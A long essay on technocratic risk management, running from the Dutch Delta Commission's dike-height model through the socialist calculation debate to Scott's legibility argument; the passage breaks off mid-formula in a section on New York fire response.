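# Technocratic Management of Risk: Can Societies and Their Technologies Be Modelled, Predicted and Steered?

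## What technocratic risk management assumes

Technocratic management of risk means governing a hazard by expert modelling, forecasting and intervention aimed at a stated goal. Procedures of this kind produce flood defences, drug approvals, reactor licences and interest rates. "Technocracy" is a looser term. Moore (2021) notes in *Architects and Engineers* that it usually refers to power exercised through special knowledge or justified by it.

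Technocracy has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, scientists, engineers or economists replace politicians and make the decisions in every field of policy. Pure cases are hard to find. In the weak form, which is the main subject here, an elected government keeps its authority but delegates particular functions, as when it gives a central bank an inflation target and lets the bank's economists set the interest rate. Defenders of the weak form usually argue that voters and their representatives should choose the ends and experts should find the best means.

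In *Power Without Knowledge* (2019), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman defines technocracy without reference to experts. He counts any politics that aims to solve social and economic problems as technocratic, including a voter's support for a particular cure for unemployment. Moore objects that a critique of technocracy in this sense becomes a critique of nearly all modern democratic politics. That seems right, and the narrower definition, which includes experts, is more useful for studying hazards.

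### Origins

The French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon argued in the early nineteenth century that scientists, engineers and industrialists should direct society's affairs. The American engineer William H. Smyth coined the word "technocracy" in 1919, the year the economist Thorstein Veblen published the essays that became *The Engineers and the Price System*. National planning boards had helped run economies during the First World War, and Moore counts their success among the technocracy movement's inspirations.

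Technocracy was briefly a popular cause in the winter of 1932–33. With the Depression near its worst, groups around the engineer Howard Scott won front-page coverage for a plan to abolish prices and distribute goods according to the energy used to make them. Interest faded after Scott gave a confusing national radio address in January 1933. The movement had also predicted that the price system would collapse, in 1937 according to one version and before 1940 according to another.

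The weak form has different and more successful origins. During the Second World War the British and then the American forces employed scientists to study military operations using data, on questions such as where to place radar and how large convoys should be. In this work, called operations research, the scientists advised the commanders, who made the decisions. After the war RAND, a research organisation that grew out of work for the US Air Force, developed it into systems analysis, which compared whole alternative programmes by cost and effectiveness. Robert McNamara brought the method into the Pentagon when he became Secretary of Defense in 1961, and in 1965 President Johnson ordered civilian agencies to budget in a similar way.

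Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert*, a profile of the RAND researcher, traces predictive decision and risk analysis to the 1950s and 1960s, when scarce computing power favoured methods that recommend a single best answer from a single best estimate. Computing power is no longer scarce, but Lempert (2025) writes in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that the usual tools for bringing expert knowledge into policy still rest on predictions. He thinks these tools often do harm under present conditions.

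### The cycle and its four premises

Textbook risk management is a cycle of five steps. The manager identifies a hazard, estimates the probability and size of the loss, compares the estimate with a level that society tolerates, intervenes if the risk is too high, and monitors the result, which starts the cycle again. Dutch flood law is a clear example. The country has divided its low-lying land into dike-ring areas, each enclosed by an unbroken line of dikes, dunes or high ground, and each area has had a statutory protection standard since 1996. According to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014), inspectors test all the defences every six years, and a failed test leads to a reinforcement project.

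Lempert calls the underlying order of work "predict then act". The analyst asks what future conditions will be, then which decision is best under them, and only then how far the decision depends on the forecast. Four claims have to hold for this to work:

- Representation: the manager can collect and encode what matters about the system.
- Prediction: the manager can forecast the consequences of acting or not acting, with known reliability.
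- Steering: acting on the forecast moves the system towards the goal.
- Given goals: society has settled the goal and the acceptable level of risk before the experts start.

The conclusion, which depends on every premise, is that experts who follow the cycle will bring the hazard to the level society has chosen.

Technocratic risk management assumes that its models represent the risks that matter. An engineer who calculates only the chance of water coming over the top of a dike can be exactly right and still lose the polder when the foundation gives way. Friedrich Hayek disputed this premise when he argued against central planning on the grounds that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A second assumption is that outcomes can be predicted, since without prediction even a perfect description of the present gives no ground for preferring one action to another. Rough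 predictions can be enough. A fire insurer can set sound premiums without knowing which houses will burn next year because it knows roughly how many will. A third assumption is that events can be steered, which prediction does not guarantee. Astronomers forecast eclipses to the second but cannot change them. The last assumption is that someone has already settled the goal. Otherwise the experts must choose it, and they can no longer say that they merely serve an end others picked.

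Friedman reached a similar list by asking what a technocrat would have to know. As Moore reports it, the technocrat needs to know which problems are real and significant, what causes them, which actions would relieve them, and what those actions would cost and what side effects they would have. This list covers representation, prediction and steering, but not given goals, because Friedman takes the relief of suffering as the technocrat's agreed aim and asks only whether the knowledge is available. His doubt centres on human behaviour. Gunn (2020), in *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory*, explains that even a policy on epidemics or climate works through laws meant to change what people do, so its makers have to predict how people with varied beliefs will interpret those laws. For any particular hazard, it is therefore useful to ask how much of the forecast depends on predicting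 what people will do.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The prediction claim includes the phrase "known reliability", and the economist Frank Knight worked out what that requires. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" only for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too nearly unique for anyone to form such a group. Grouping lets an insurer with ten thousand policies expect a fairly steady total cost, even though the outcome of each policy is unknown.

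Knight drew the distinction between risk and uncertainty less rigidly than people who borrow it tend to. He wrote that a unique case poses no problem if somebody can calculate a real probability for it, and that even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped. He also made one exception for calculable risks. When a decision puts a person's whole fortune or life at stake, long-run averages don't help, because there may be no long run.

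Here, risk means a hazard whose possible outcomes and probabilities someone can state with some justification. Deep uncertainty means that the probabilities, and sometimes the possible outcomes, are unknown or disputed. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it more broadly, as a condition in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the right model of the system, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. This definition covers the failure of three of the four claims, those about representation, prediction and given goals. Disagreement over values is a separate problem, because no amount of data would resolve it.

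Complexity is one source of deep uncertainty. A complex system has many interacting parts, and nobody can work out their joint behaviour by studying each part separately. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty*, attributes the deep uncertainty of such systems partly to intrinsic limits on predicting them and partly to their continual change, which means nobody ever understands them completely.

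Novelty is another source of uncertainty. A transformative technology is one that people expect to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The current candidate is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Knight's method of grouping similar cases to estimate probabilities is of little use here, because there has been only one industrial revolution, or a handful of comparable changes on a generous count, and no two of them were much alike.

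### A case where the claims roughly hold

On 1 February 1953 a North Sea storm surge breached the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places, killed more than 1,800 people and flooded over 150,000 hectares. Until then, according to *Optimization of multiple storm surge risk mitigation strategies for an Island City* (2018), the usual practice was to build to the highest recorded flood plus three feet. The government appointed a Delta Commission of hydraulic engineers, which asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be.

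*Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (David van Dantzig, 1956) builds on a finding by the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder, who plotted the yearly frequency of high tides at Hook of Holland from 1888 to 1937 against their height. On logarithmic paper the frequencies fell along a straight line, which means that each equal increase in height divides the frequency by the same factor. Because the frequency never reaches zero on such a line, no dike is high enough to be perfectly safe, so van Dantzig asked at what height another centimetre stops being worth its cost.

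He assumed that a polder suffers no loss while the sea stays below the critical height *H* of its dikes, and loses everything, a value *V*, when the sea rises above it. Write *P(H)* for the yearly probability that it does. The expected loss in any year is then *P(H)V*. To cover all future years the state would have to set aside a sum of *P(H)V/r*, where *r* is the rate of interest less the rate at which the wealth behind the dike grows. Building costs a fixed amount *I*₀ plus *k* for each metre above the present height *H*₀. The total to minimise is

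$$C(H) = I_0 + k\,(H - H_0) + \frac{P(H)\,V}{r}, \qquad P(H) = e^{-(H-A)/B}$$

where *A* and *B* describe Wemelsfelder's line. One more metre always costs *k*. What it saves shrinks as the dike grows, because there is less and less risk left to remove. The two are equal when

$$P^{*} = \frac{k\,B\,r}{V}$$

and the best height follows as *H*\* = *A* − *B* ln *P*\*. The starting height drops out.

TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a teaching text, lists the values that the Delta Commission used for South Holland: *V* = 24.2 billion guilders, *r* = 0.015, *k* = 40.1 million guilders per metre, *I*₀ = 110 million, *A* = 1.96 metres, *B* = 0.33 metres and a starting height of 3.25 metres. They give an optimal probability of about 8 in a million per year, or 1 in 125,000, and a height of 5.83 metres. Running other heights through the same formula shows the shape of the curve (costs in millions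 of guilders):

| Dike height | Yearly chance of a higher sea | Building cost | Discounted expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.50 m | 1 in 2,200 | 160 | 733 | 893 |
| 5.00 m | 1 in 10,000 | 180 | 161 | 341 |
| 5.83 m | 1 in 125,000 | 213 | 13 | 226 |
| 6.50 m | 1 in 940,000 | 240 | 2 | 242 |

In van Dantzig's model, building a dike too low wastes more money than building it too high. A dike 67 centimetres too high wastes 16 million guilders, while one 83 centimetres too low wastes 115 million. He knew that several of his constants were poor estimates, so he erred on the side of caution. In a fuller version of the model, which allowed for sinking land and a rising sea, he used the least favourable realistic value of every constant at once and got a height of 6.73 metres. He thought that combination rather pessimistic and called roughly 6.00 metres a reasonable estimate of a sufficiently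 safe height.

He would not set a price on a life. The amounts the state spent per head to prevent deaths at railway crossings and in factories were too uneven to give him a norm. He proposed multiplying *V* by some factor to cover lives and the shock of a disaster, and wrote that the responsible authorities should choose the factor, rather than scientists. He also conceded that choosing the uncertain constants already meant making part of the decision, so the line between ends and means was a little blurred.

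In 1958 the government set the standard for Central Holland at 1 in 10,000 a year, which meant a design level of 5.00 metres at Hook of Holland. Accounts differ on how much the mathematics influenced this choice. Kind writes that the 1 in 10,000 resulted from the cost-benefit analysis. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, calls the analysis one argument among several and not the most important, and reports that van Dantzig was greatly disappointed by a level he thought far too low. Eijgenraam's version fits the arithmetic better. He also reports that the Commission guessed that real floods would be 12.5 times rarer than water levels above the design height. Multiplying 10,000 by 12.5 gives exactly the formula's 125,000, which raises some suspicion about which number came first.

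The method works as well as it does for floods partly because most of the hazard depends on one measurable quantity, the height of the sea. The tide supplies a fresh observation twice a day, so Knight's group of instances exists. The sea has no beliefs and does not respond to Dutch law, so the trouble Friedman sees in forecasting people hardly arises. Raising a dike acts directly on the term in the formula that matters. After 1953 few Dutch citizens disputed the goal, and the largest part of the loss had a price in guilders. The best dike height also depends on the logarithm of the estimated damage. On the Delta Commission's values, doubling that estimate raises the best dike by only 23 centimetres, at a cost of about 9 million guilders, so a manager whose estimate is wrong by a factor of two can still build nearly the right dike.

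The prediction claim is the weakest of the four because it relies on fifty years of tide records to estimate a flood expected once in 125,000 years. Van Dantzig admitted there were no grounds for assuming that the line fitted to those records holds in the long run, and he noticed that the highest floods tended to lie above it. Reactor engineers must extrapolate in the same way from far fewer events. Van Dantzig also wondered whether a society experiences enough comparable disasters for average loss to be the right guide, which is close to Knight's exception for the gambler who stakes everything.

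Half a century later Eijgenraam could check the guesses. The Dutch economy had grown by roughly 3.8 per cent a year, against the 2 per cent assumed, while the sea at Hook of Holland had been rising by about 22 centimetres a century, against a metre in the pessimistic case. By luck the errors nearly cancelled, and the expected loss had grown about as fast as in the pessimistic case. But van Dantzig's formula subtracts growth from interest, and at the actual growth rate the difference shrank to 0.2 per cent, which makes the recommended heightening extremely large. Eijgenraam showed that the formula was also wrong in principle, because it returns the dike to the same flood probability after each reinforcement even though there is more to lose behind it every time. The better policy keeps the expected yearly loss within a fixed band, so the tolerated flood probability has to fall as the country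 gets richer.

A worse fault was in how Van Dantzig's model represented flooding. It counted only water that rises above the dike's critical height, but later Dutch risk analyses found that dikes often fail before the water gets that high, because of weaknesses in the soil. TU Delft reports that river dikes designed for a water level expected once in 1,250 years often had failure probabilities nearer 1 in 100. Partly for that reason, the Netherlands in 2017 replaced its standards for water levels with standards for the probability of flooding.

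## Dispersed knowledge: can a planner collect what it needs to know?

The Dutch flood model needed only a few numbers, and it still left out an important factor, the soil under the dikes. An economy has millions of variables, so central planning is a much harder test of the representation claim. Economists have argued about central planning since 1920 in the socialist calculation debate. The central issue is dispersed knowledge, which is knowledge of particular circumstances that is spread among many people, who can only partly put it into words.

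A central planner has to compute the plan and collect the data for the calculation. It may also have to discover things that nobody knows yet, because the knowledge appears only when people try something. People on both sides of the debate over planning often confuse these three problems. A faster computer solves the first but may not help with the other two.

### Mises: no markets, no prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He was willing to suppose that the planners know exactly which goods people need most. His argument has four premises:

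1. Under full socialism the community owns all the means of production, including mines, machines and half-finished goods.
2. Nobody buys or sells goods that only the community can own, so those goods have no money prices.
3. Modern production passes through many stages, and choosing between two methods means comparing different bundles of inputs.
4. Only money prices provide a common unit for that comparison.

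He concluded that the planners could never tell which method of production was cheapest. In his example of a railway, the builder in a market economy compares the cost of the line with the savings on transport, both in money. A socialist ministry has to compare tonnes of iron and hours of labour with easier journeys, and has no common unit for doing so. It can still decide to build, but only on a vague estimate.

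Many socialists thought hours of labour could serve as the unit of economic calculation. Mises answered with an example of two products, P and Q, that each take ten hours of labour in total. P uses two units of a raw material, each of which takes an hour to extract, plus eight hours of further work. Q uses one unit and nine hours of further work. The products are equal in labour hours, yet P uses twice as much of the material, which may be scarce.

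Mises conceded several limits to his argument. People could still trade consumer goods, so a cigar might come to trade for five cigarettes. An economy in which nothing ever changed could keep using the methods it inherited. A state enterprise inside a market economy can also calculate, because it buys its materials at market prices. Van Dantzig's figure of 40.1 million guilders per metre of dike came from a country where people traded labour and materials, so market prices already reflected much of his costs. Mises also left some things out of money calculation. If a waterworks might spoil a waterfall, he thought people should weigh the waterfall's beauty directly.

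The fourth premise is the weak one. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed how to find the best production plan with fixed limits on materials and machines. The solution also gives a number for each scarce input, equal to how much more the economy could produce with one extra unit of it. Planners can use these numbers as prices without any trading. So rational calculation without markets is logically possible, provided the planner has the necessary data.

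### Lange's reply

The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in "On the Economic Theory of Socialism" (1936–37) by proposing that a Central Planning Board announce prices for all capital goods and tell managers to treat them as fixed. Managers would choose the cheapest combination of inputs and expand output until the cost of one more unit equalled its price. Consumers would buy what they chose. The Board would watch for shortages and surpluses. If managers ordered 12 million tonnes of steel and the mills made 10 million, the Board would raise the price until orders matched output.

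The Board needs to know only whether stocks are running down or piling up, not anyone's technology or tastes. Lange thought the scheme would work better than a real market because incomes would be more equal and short-term swings of opinion would no longer drive long-term investment. He also credited Mises with forcing socialists to think about accounting, and suggested that the future Ministry of Socialization put up a statue of him in gratitude.

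Friedrich Hayek replied to Lange's scheme in 1940. According to the historian Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Hayek asked what would motivate the managers and what would stop them from cheating. To check that a manager had chosen the cheapest method, an inspector would have to work out the cost of every alternative, which would take an enormous bureaucracy. These objections remain untested because no country ever adopted Lange's scheme, and Poland got Soviet-style planning instead.

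### Hayek: nobody has all the data

Hayek's deeper objection, made in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), was that no single mind ever has all the facts about resources, techniques and wants. He granted that if one did, finding the best plan would be a problem of pure logic. But the facts exist as scattered and often contradictory fragments, known to the people on the spot. One of his examples is a shipper who earns his living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper's knowledge is valuable but goes out of date within days.

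Reporting such knowledge to the centre destroys much of it. To compile statistics, officials have to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be exactly what a particular decision depends on. (James Scott's work on legibility, the degree to which officials have simplified a society so that they can see and act on it, starts from similar losses.)

Hayek thought prices solve the problem because they let people act well on very little information, without anyone having to collect the facts in one place. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Tin users everywhere economise and makers of substitutes produce more, though hardly any of them know which event caused the rise.

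Hayek's argument depends on change. He wrote that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and he accused planners of underrating how often this happens. A planner should therefore do best where technology and wants are stable, because last year's data will still be roughly right. The same applies to the height of North Sea tides, which is very stable.

Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best available scientific knowledge, although someone has to choose the experts. Most of what a dike engineer needs to know is of this kind. Prices carry information only about things that people trade. Nobody in 1953 traded the risk of drowning in a polder, so the Dutch government could not have learned from a market how high to build its dikes. Hayek's essay is therefore a strong argument against planning the supply of tin and a much weaker one against planning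 flood defences.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek extended the point from planning to prediction. In some systems, statistics can replace knowledge of each part, as they do for a fire insurer, but in a market the result depends on how the particular parts connect. An economist can therefore predict only patterns, for example that wages out of line with demand will cause unemployment, but not which wages would cure it. Hayek admitted that nobody could test this theory of unemployment statistically, which was honest but also protects the theory from the evidence he used against his opponents.

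He thought the hard part was finding out the facts. Once economists had them, he said, modern computers should make it easy enough to derive a prediction.

### Computing the plan

The computing is harder than that. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi supposed that the planners already had their data and asked how long a computer would take to turn them into a plan. He used a linear programme, the kind of problem Kantorovich had studied. The planner has *n* quantities to choose, such as the output of each product, and *m* constraints, such as the available steel and labour. The computer looks for the quantities with the highest total value that break none of the constraints. For the standard algorithms with a guaranteed running time, that time grows as

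$$T \propto (m+n)^{3/2}\, n^{2}\, \log(1/h)$$

where *h* is the error the planner will tolerate. If the constraints grow in step with the products, the time grows as *n* to the power 3.5. Doubling the number of products makes the calculation about eleven times longer.

Shalizi took the size of the Soviet planning problem from the economist Alec Nove, who put the number of distinguishable products at about 12 million. In 2012, commercial software on a desktop machine could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously called one second. But a planner has to treat a bolt in Omsk in March and the same bolt in Minsk in June as different products. If distinguishing products by place and time multiplies the number of variables by a thousand, to 12 billion, the one second becomes about 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

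He also pointed out that a linear programme assumes that doubling the inputs doubles the output. Real factories have economies of scale, and allowing for them can make the problem far harder. This does not show that markets find the best plan, because traders and firms also have limited computing speed and settle for less than the optimum.

Optimisation has become much faster. The mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that a benchmark production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, which is some 43 million times faster. Another gain of that size would cut Shalizi's thousand years to about twelve minutes. Planners can also attempt simpler plans. In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), the computer scientist Spyridon Samothrakis, who favours planning, found it trivial to plan 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on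 ordinary hardware. That is less than a two-hundredth of Nove's count, and Samothrakis's program works out how much of everything is needed to meet a stated demand without searching for the best way to meet it. Computing looks like a minor obstacle to a tolerable plan for part of an economy, though still a real one to a perfect plan for all of it.

### Collecting the data: the Soviet Union and Chile

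Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, used "material balances" instead of Lange's price adjustments, and made little use of linear programming. Each balance was a sheet for one product, with the expected supply on one side and the expected uses on the other. If steel ran short, officials raised the steel target. Making more steel took more coal, so they had to revise the coal sheet too, and so on through the other sheets. They worked by hand and could follow this chain for only a few rounds. Suppose every rouble of output uses up 55 kopecks' worth of other output. A planner who stops after two rounds of corrections will then order about 17 per cent less than the economy needs, while one who continues for nine rounds will be almost exactly right.

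The figures that went into the sheets were also bad. In *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog essay on the history of Soviet planning, a researcher complains that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and only 10 per cent modelling. Factory managers supplied much of the information, and their future targets depended on what they reported, so they had reason to understate what they could produce and to hoard materials. Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people's rewards depend on it.

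Soviet planning had mixed results. The Soviet Union built a large heavy industry within about a decade, out-produced Germany in tanks during the war and launched the first satellite. Western estimates put its economic growth above 5 per cent a year in the 1950s and at around 2 per cent by the early 1980s. It was always worse at producing consumer goods. Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist who wrote the foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, cites official statistics showing that 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from state shops. He was writing against socialism and chose his figures accordingly, but the shortages are undisputed. This pattern roughly fits Hayek's argument, since steel tonnage is easier to report to Moscow than how well a shoe fits.

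The knowledge argument doesn't explain the worst Soviet disaster, though. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu points out that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as he could, causing the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. The problem was his goal, and a better-informed planner with the same goal might have killed more people.

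Nobody found out whether computers would have helped. In 1962 the Soviet mathematician Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network for planning. The proposal alarmed Washington enough that the CIA set up a task force. The Soviet leadership balked at the cost, more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and never built the network.

Chile tried something smaller in 1971, when Salvador Allende's socialist government hired the British management theorist Stafford Beer to design Project Cybersyn. State-run factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, and a computer program checked them for readings out of line with each factory's recent record. The designers wanted each factory to have a chance to correct a problem itself before anyone reported it to higher levels. Beer's team was building an alarm system and did not expect to calculate an optimal national plan.

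Cybersyn's best-known success came during the truck owners' strike of October 1972, when officials used its telex network to find out which roads were open and where they could send the few trucks still running. The project's statistics had little to do with this. The daily reporting worked less well. In one episode from the histories of the project, the manager of a cement works noticed a coal shortage, went to the mine and dealt with it himself. Cybersyn's warning reached him several days later. The episode illustrates Hayek's point about the man on the spot. The coup of September 1973 ended the project while it was only partly in operation, so it provides evidence that a telex network is useful in an emergency but very little evidence about planning an economy.

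### Discovering what nobody knows yet

The main claim of the Cosmos Institute's essay *AI won't fix central planning* is that even collecting every fact that anyone in the country knows would not be enough for a planner. The institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, takes an example from the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother with a crying baby pays a salesman five dollars for a toy, then sees that it is only a clear container full of marbles, which she could have put together in her own kitchen for less than a dollar. She already had all the facts but had not noticed what they made possible.

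Sony's Walkman is a stronger case. Co-founder Akio Morita launched it in 1979 despite his colleagues' objections and surveys showing that consumers had no interest in a tape player that could not record. According to the Cosmos Institute, the surveys could not have captured the demand because the product itself created part of it. A planner with perfect data on Japanese preferences in 1978 would have had no reason to make the Walkman.

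The example is less damaging to planning than it seems. Morita ran a large company and overruled his own market research, and a minister for electronics could have made the same guess. Markets and ministries differ in what happens when such guesses are wrong. Many firms bet their own money on different ideas, and those that guess badly lose it and stop. A single ministry makes fewer bets and is under less pressure to abandon the bad ones. I therefore think planners need a way to run many trials and end the failures, and a market is the best-known way to do that.

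### Planning inside firms and in wartime

Large companies are hard to explain if central planning cannot work. Managers at Walmart and Amazon forecast demand, set targets and direct goods without holding auctions between departments, and each company's annual sales exceed the national output of most countries. Marxist writers have taken such firms as proof that planning on a national scale is feasible.

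Mises had already considered the comparison between a firm and a planned economy. The directors of a big enterprise can see which branches waste resources because each branch has its own accounts, but those accounts rely on prices from markets outside the firm. Hayek added that even a highly mechanised plant depends on being able to buy roof tiles or stationery at short notice. Firms also have rivals, so one that plans badly shrinks or goes bankrupt. These arguments explain why a firm differs from a centrally planned economy, but anyone who makes them also concedes that planners can run something very large, as long as it can use outside prices and can fail.

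Wartime planning is harder to dismiss, since governments then directed much of the economy. The Viennese philosopher Otto Neurath concluded from the First World War that a state could manage production in physical quantities, without money, and Mises was partly writing against him. In the Second World War, American officials first gave military contracts priority ratings, but they gave out so many high ratings that a rating no longer guaranteed any metal. From 1943 the Controlled Materials Plan rationed three metals, steel, copper and aluminium. Officials divided the available tonnage among the armed services and other agencies, which divided it among their contractors. American factories built roughly 300,000 military aircraft during the war.

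The plan worked partly because officials in Washington didn't try to know very much. They controlled three scarce inputs and left nearly all other decisions to the contractors. The government was also the main customer and knew what it wanted. It started from the prices and methods of a working market economy. Mises had predicted that the memory of such an economy would keep production sensible for a while, and four years of war was too short to show how long.

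### Machine learning reopens the question

Late in life Lange called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age and claimed that a computer could solve its equations in under half a second. In 2016 the Alibaba founder Jack Ma made a similar prediction, that access to all kinds of data might let planners find the market's invisible hand. AI systems that learn from text, images and sensor readings have revived the idea, because they might pick up the unspoken knowledge that statistics leave out.

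Acemoglu considers this only a superficial challenge to Hayek. He doubts that an AI could do all the collecting and computing that a market does, and thinks the concentration of power would be dangerous even if it could. He adds that Hayek was concerned with adapting to change and creating information, as well as processing it. He sees a deeper challenge in the AI industry, where a few companies are centralising information and much of humanity may come to rely on the same model for it. He concludes that keeping knowledge decentralised may now require regulation.

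The Cosmos Institute essay goes further and argues that a model could not acquire the unspoken knowledge at all. Its example is a bank manager who senses during a meeting that a borrower is in trouble. Someone has to decide what to record as training data, so the model would miss whatever that person thought unimportant. This argument is overstated, because learning systems often find useful signals that nobody told them to look for. The essay itself concedes that driving once seemed to need the same sort of unspoken skill and that machines can now do it. The stronger objection is that people have reasons to hide what they know. A borrower who hides his troubles from the bank will also hide them from its software, and a factory manager who gains by understating his capacity has no reason to give a planning system the true figure. Samothrakis assumes that everyone involved has an interest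 in cooperating. He accepts that the knowledge objection is still valid, and responds by limiting his plan to necessities such as food, electricity and health care, where wants are similar and change slowly.

In June 2026 Ricardo Alonzo Fernández Salguero tried to settle part of the argument by simulation, in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*. His program generates artificial economies with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. A planner receives demand figures with an average error of about 3 per cent, works out how much each sector must produce and gives priority to essential goods. In a simulated market, firms respond to prices over ten periods. A "meta-market" adds stronger price smoothing and more hedging. A separate part of the program scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution, under 25 weightings.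 Lower scores are better.

| Simulated economies | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| 5 held-out economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 further economies | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner beat the meta-market in every economy under every weighting. A search for conditions that would reverse this result found none, but it ran for only eighteen steps for each type of economy. In a simulated fuel shortage, the planner left about 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, while the market left 78 per cent unmet.

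Fernández Salguero openly explains why. The program assigns firms to sectors at random and lets no new firms enter, so 61 of the 150 sectors in a typical economy have no producer. The planner knows the full table of which industries supply which, but the firms don't use it. The scoring fixes the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. A rule also raises the planner's essential supply towards 94 per cent of demand where capacity allows, and the market has no similar rule. Despite its title, the study doesn't test polycentric planning, in which many partly independent bodies make decisions, because the simulated regions make none.

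The simulation's most serious fault on dispersed knowledge is that it gives the planner a slightly inaccurate copy of the local information that Hayek said no centre could collect. The simulation therefore assumes the representation claim and tests only what follows from it. Fernández Salguero proposes a better version, in which households and firms know only their own circumstances and the planner has to learn the rest from late, incomplete and sometimes dishonest reports.

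## Legibility and wicked problems: how planners describe what they manage

Unlike the planner in Fernández Salguero's simulation, real administrators work from records, and somebody has to decide beforehand what those records will include. A tax office might record who owns a field and how much it yields, but not who may graze a cow there after the harvest. Hayek complained that such records lose local detail. The political scientist James C. Scott went further in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), arguing that officials then use their power to make the place match the record.

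### Scott's mechanism

The argument has four steps:

1. Officials record the few features that matter for their purpose, which makes a society or a landscape legible to them.
2. They design an improved version made up of only those features, so the record becomes the plan.
3. They rebuild the real place to match the plan.
4. Practical knowledge that nobody recorded falls out of use, and with it the means of noticing and repairing mistakes.

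Scott begins with German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from state forests, so they needed to know how much timber was standing. The forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants hammer a nail into every tree in sample plots, using a different colour for each of five sizes. He worked out the number of trees of each size from the nails left over. Foresters combined such counts with tables of the timber in a standard tree. The tables left out the firewood, acorns, resin and grazing that villagers took from the same woods, and the insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile.

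A mixed forest is hard to count, so later foresters planted Norway spruce of a single age in straight rows and cleared away the undergrowth. The first crop grew very well, partly because it fed on soil the old forest had built up. Spruce takes about eighty years to mature, so the damage took roughly a century to show. Scott cites a German forester's estimate that yields fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters eventually put up nesting boxes and brought in ant colonies to replace some of what their predecessors had removed.

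As a revenue scheme, though, this made more sense than it sounds. If every harvest after the first were a quarter smaller, for ever, a first harvest 11 per cent larger would make up for the loss at the 1.5 per cent discount rate that the Delta Commission used for dikes. The villagers' losses were immediate and did not appear in the accounts.

Scott calls the missing practical knowledge *métis*, a Greek word for cunning. People acquire it through long practice at tasks that are similar but never identical. One of his examples is Native Americans' advice to settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear. Unlike a date in an almanac, the leaves respond to the warmth of each spring. But an agronomist could test this advice and print it in one sentence, so some of what officials overlook is knowledge they could have written down if they had asked.

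President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania had a kinder goal than the German foresters. He wanted to gather farmers from scattered homesteads into villages where the government could provide schools, clinics and clean water. The move was voluntary at first, but he made it compulsory in December 1973. By 1976 officials and militia had moved at least five million people, in many places burning the old houses so that nobody could return.

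The planners laid out houses in rows along the roads, where lorries and inspectors could reach them, and paid much less attention to soil, water and firewood. According to Scott, 60 per cent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation. Many farmers lived too far from their fields to guard the crops against birds and baboons. They had traditionally grown several crops together and moved on when the soil was exhausted, which spread the risk of drought and pests. Officials thought this backward and pressed farmers to plant single crops in rows. Officials also competed to report the most villages founded, an instance of Goodhart's law.

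Tanzania had to import large amounts of food between 1973 and 1975, and Nyerere said the money would have bought a cow for every family. Drought and higher oil prices caused part of the shortage, so the shortage is a poor measure of the harm done by villagisation. Primary school enrolment also rose steeply that decade. The case most clearly illustrates step three of the argument, since the government moved the people to fit the layout.

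Scott thought that four conditions together produce disaster: a legible society, great confidence in scientific design, a state willing to use force, and a public too weak to resist. Modern democracies commonly meet the first two, which he did not think dangerous without the others. This is why *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) reads him as an opponent of authoritarian power rather than of science.

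### New York's fire companies

New York in the 1970s had elections, courts and strong unions, so it is a useful test of whether Scott's mechanism can do harm without a dictatorship. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) reports that the city's fire alarms rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968 while firefighting resources hardly changed. Some companies, the crews of a single engine or ladder truck, answered more than 8,000 alarms a year. Mayor John Lindsay's administration brought in RAND, whose analysts worked with the Fire Department from 1968 to 1975. Kolesar was one of them, so the paper is an insider's account. The analysts slept in firehouses, rode to fires and spent months cleaning up punched cards that held five years of alarm records.

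They evaluated the department mainly by response time, and estimated travel distances with a square-root law:

$$D = c\,\sqrt{\frac{A}{N-b}}$$

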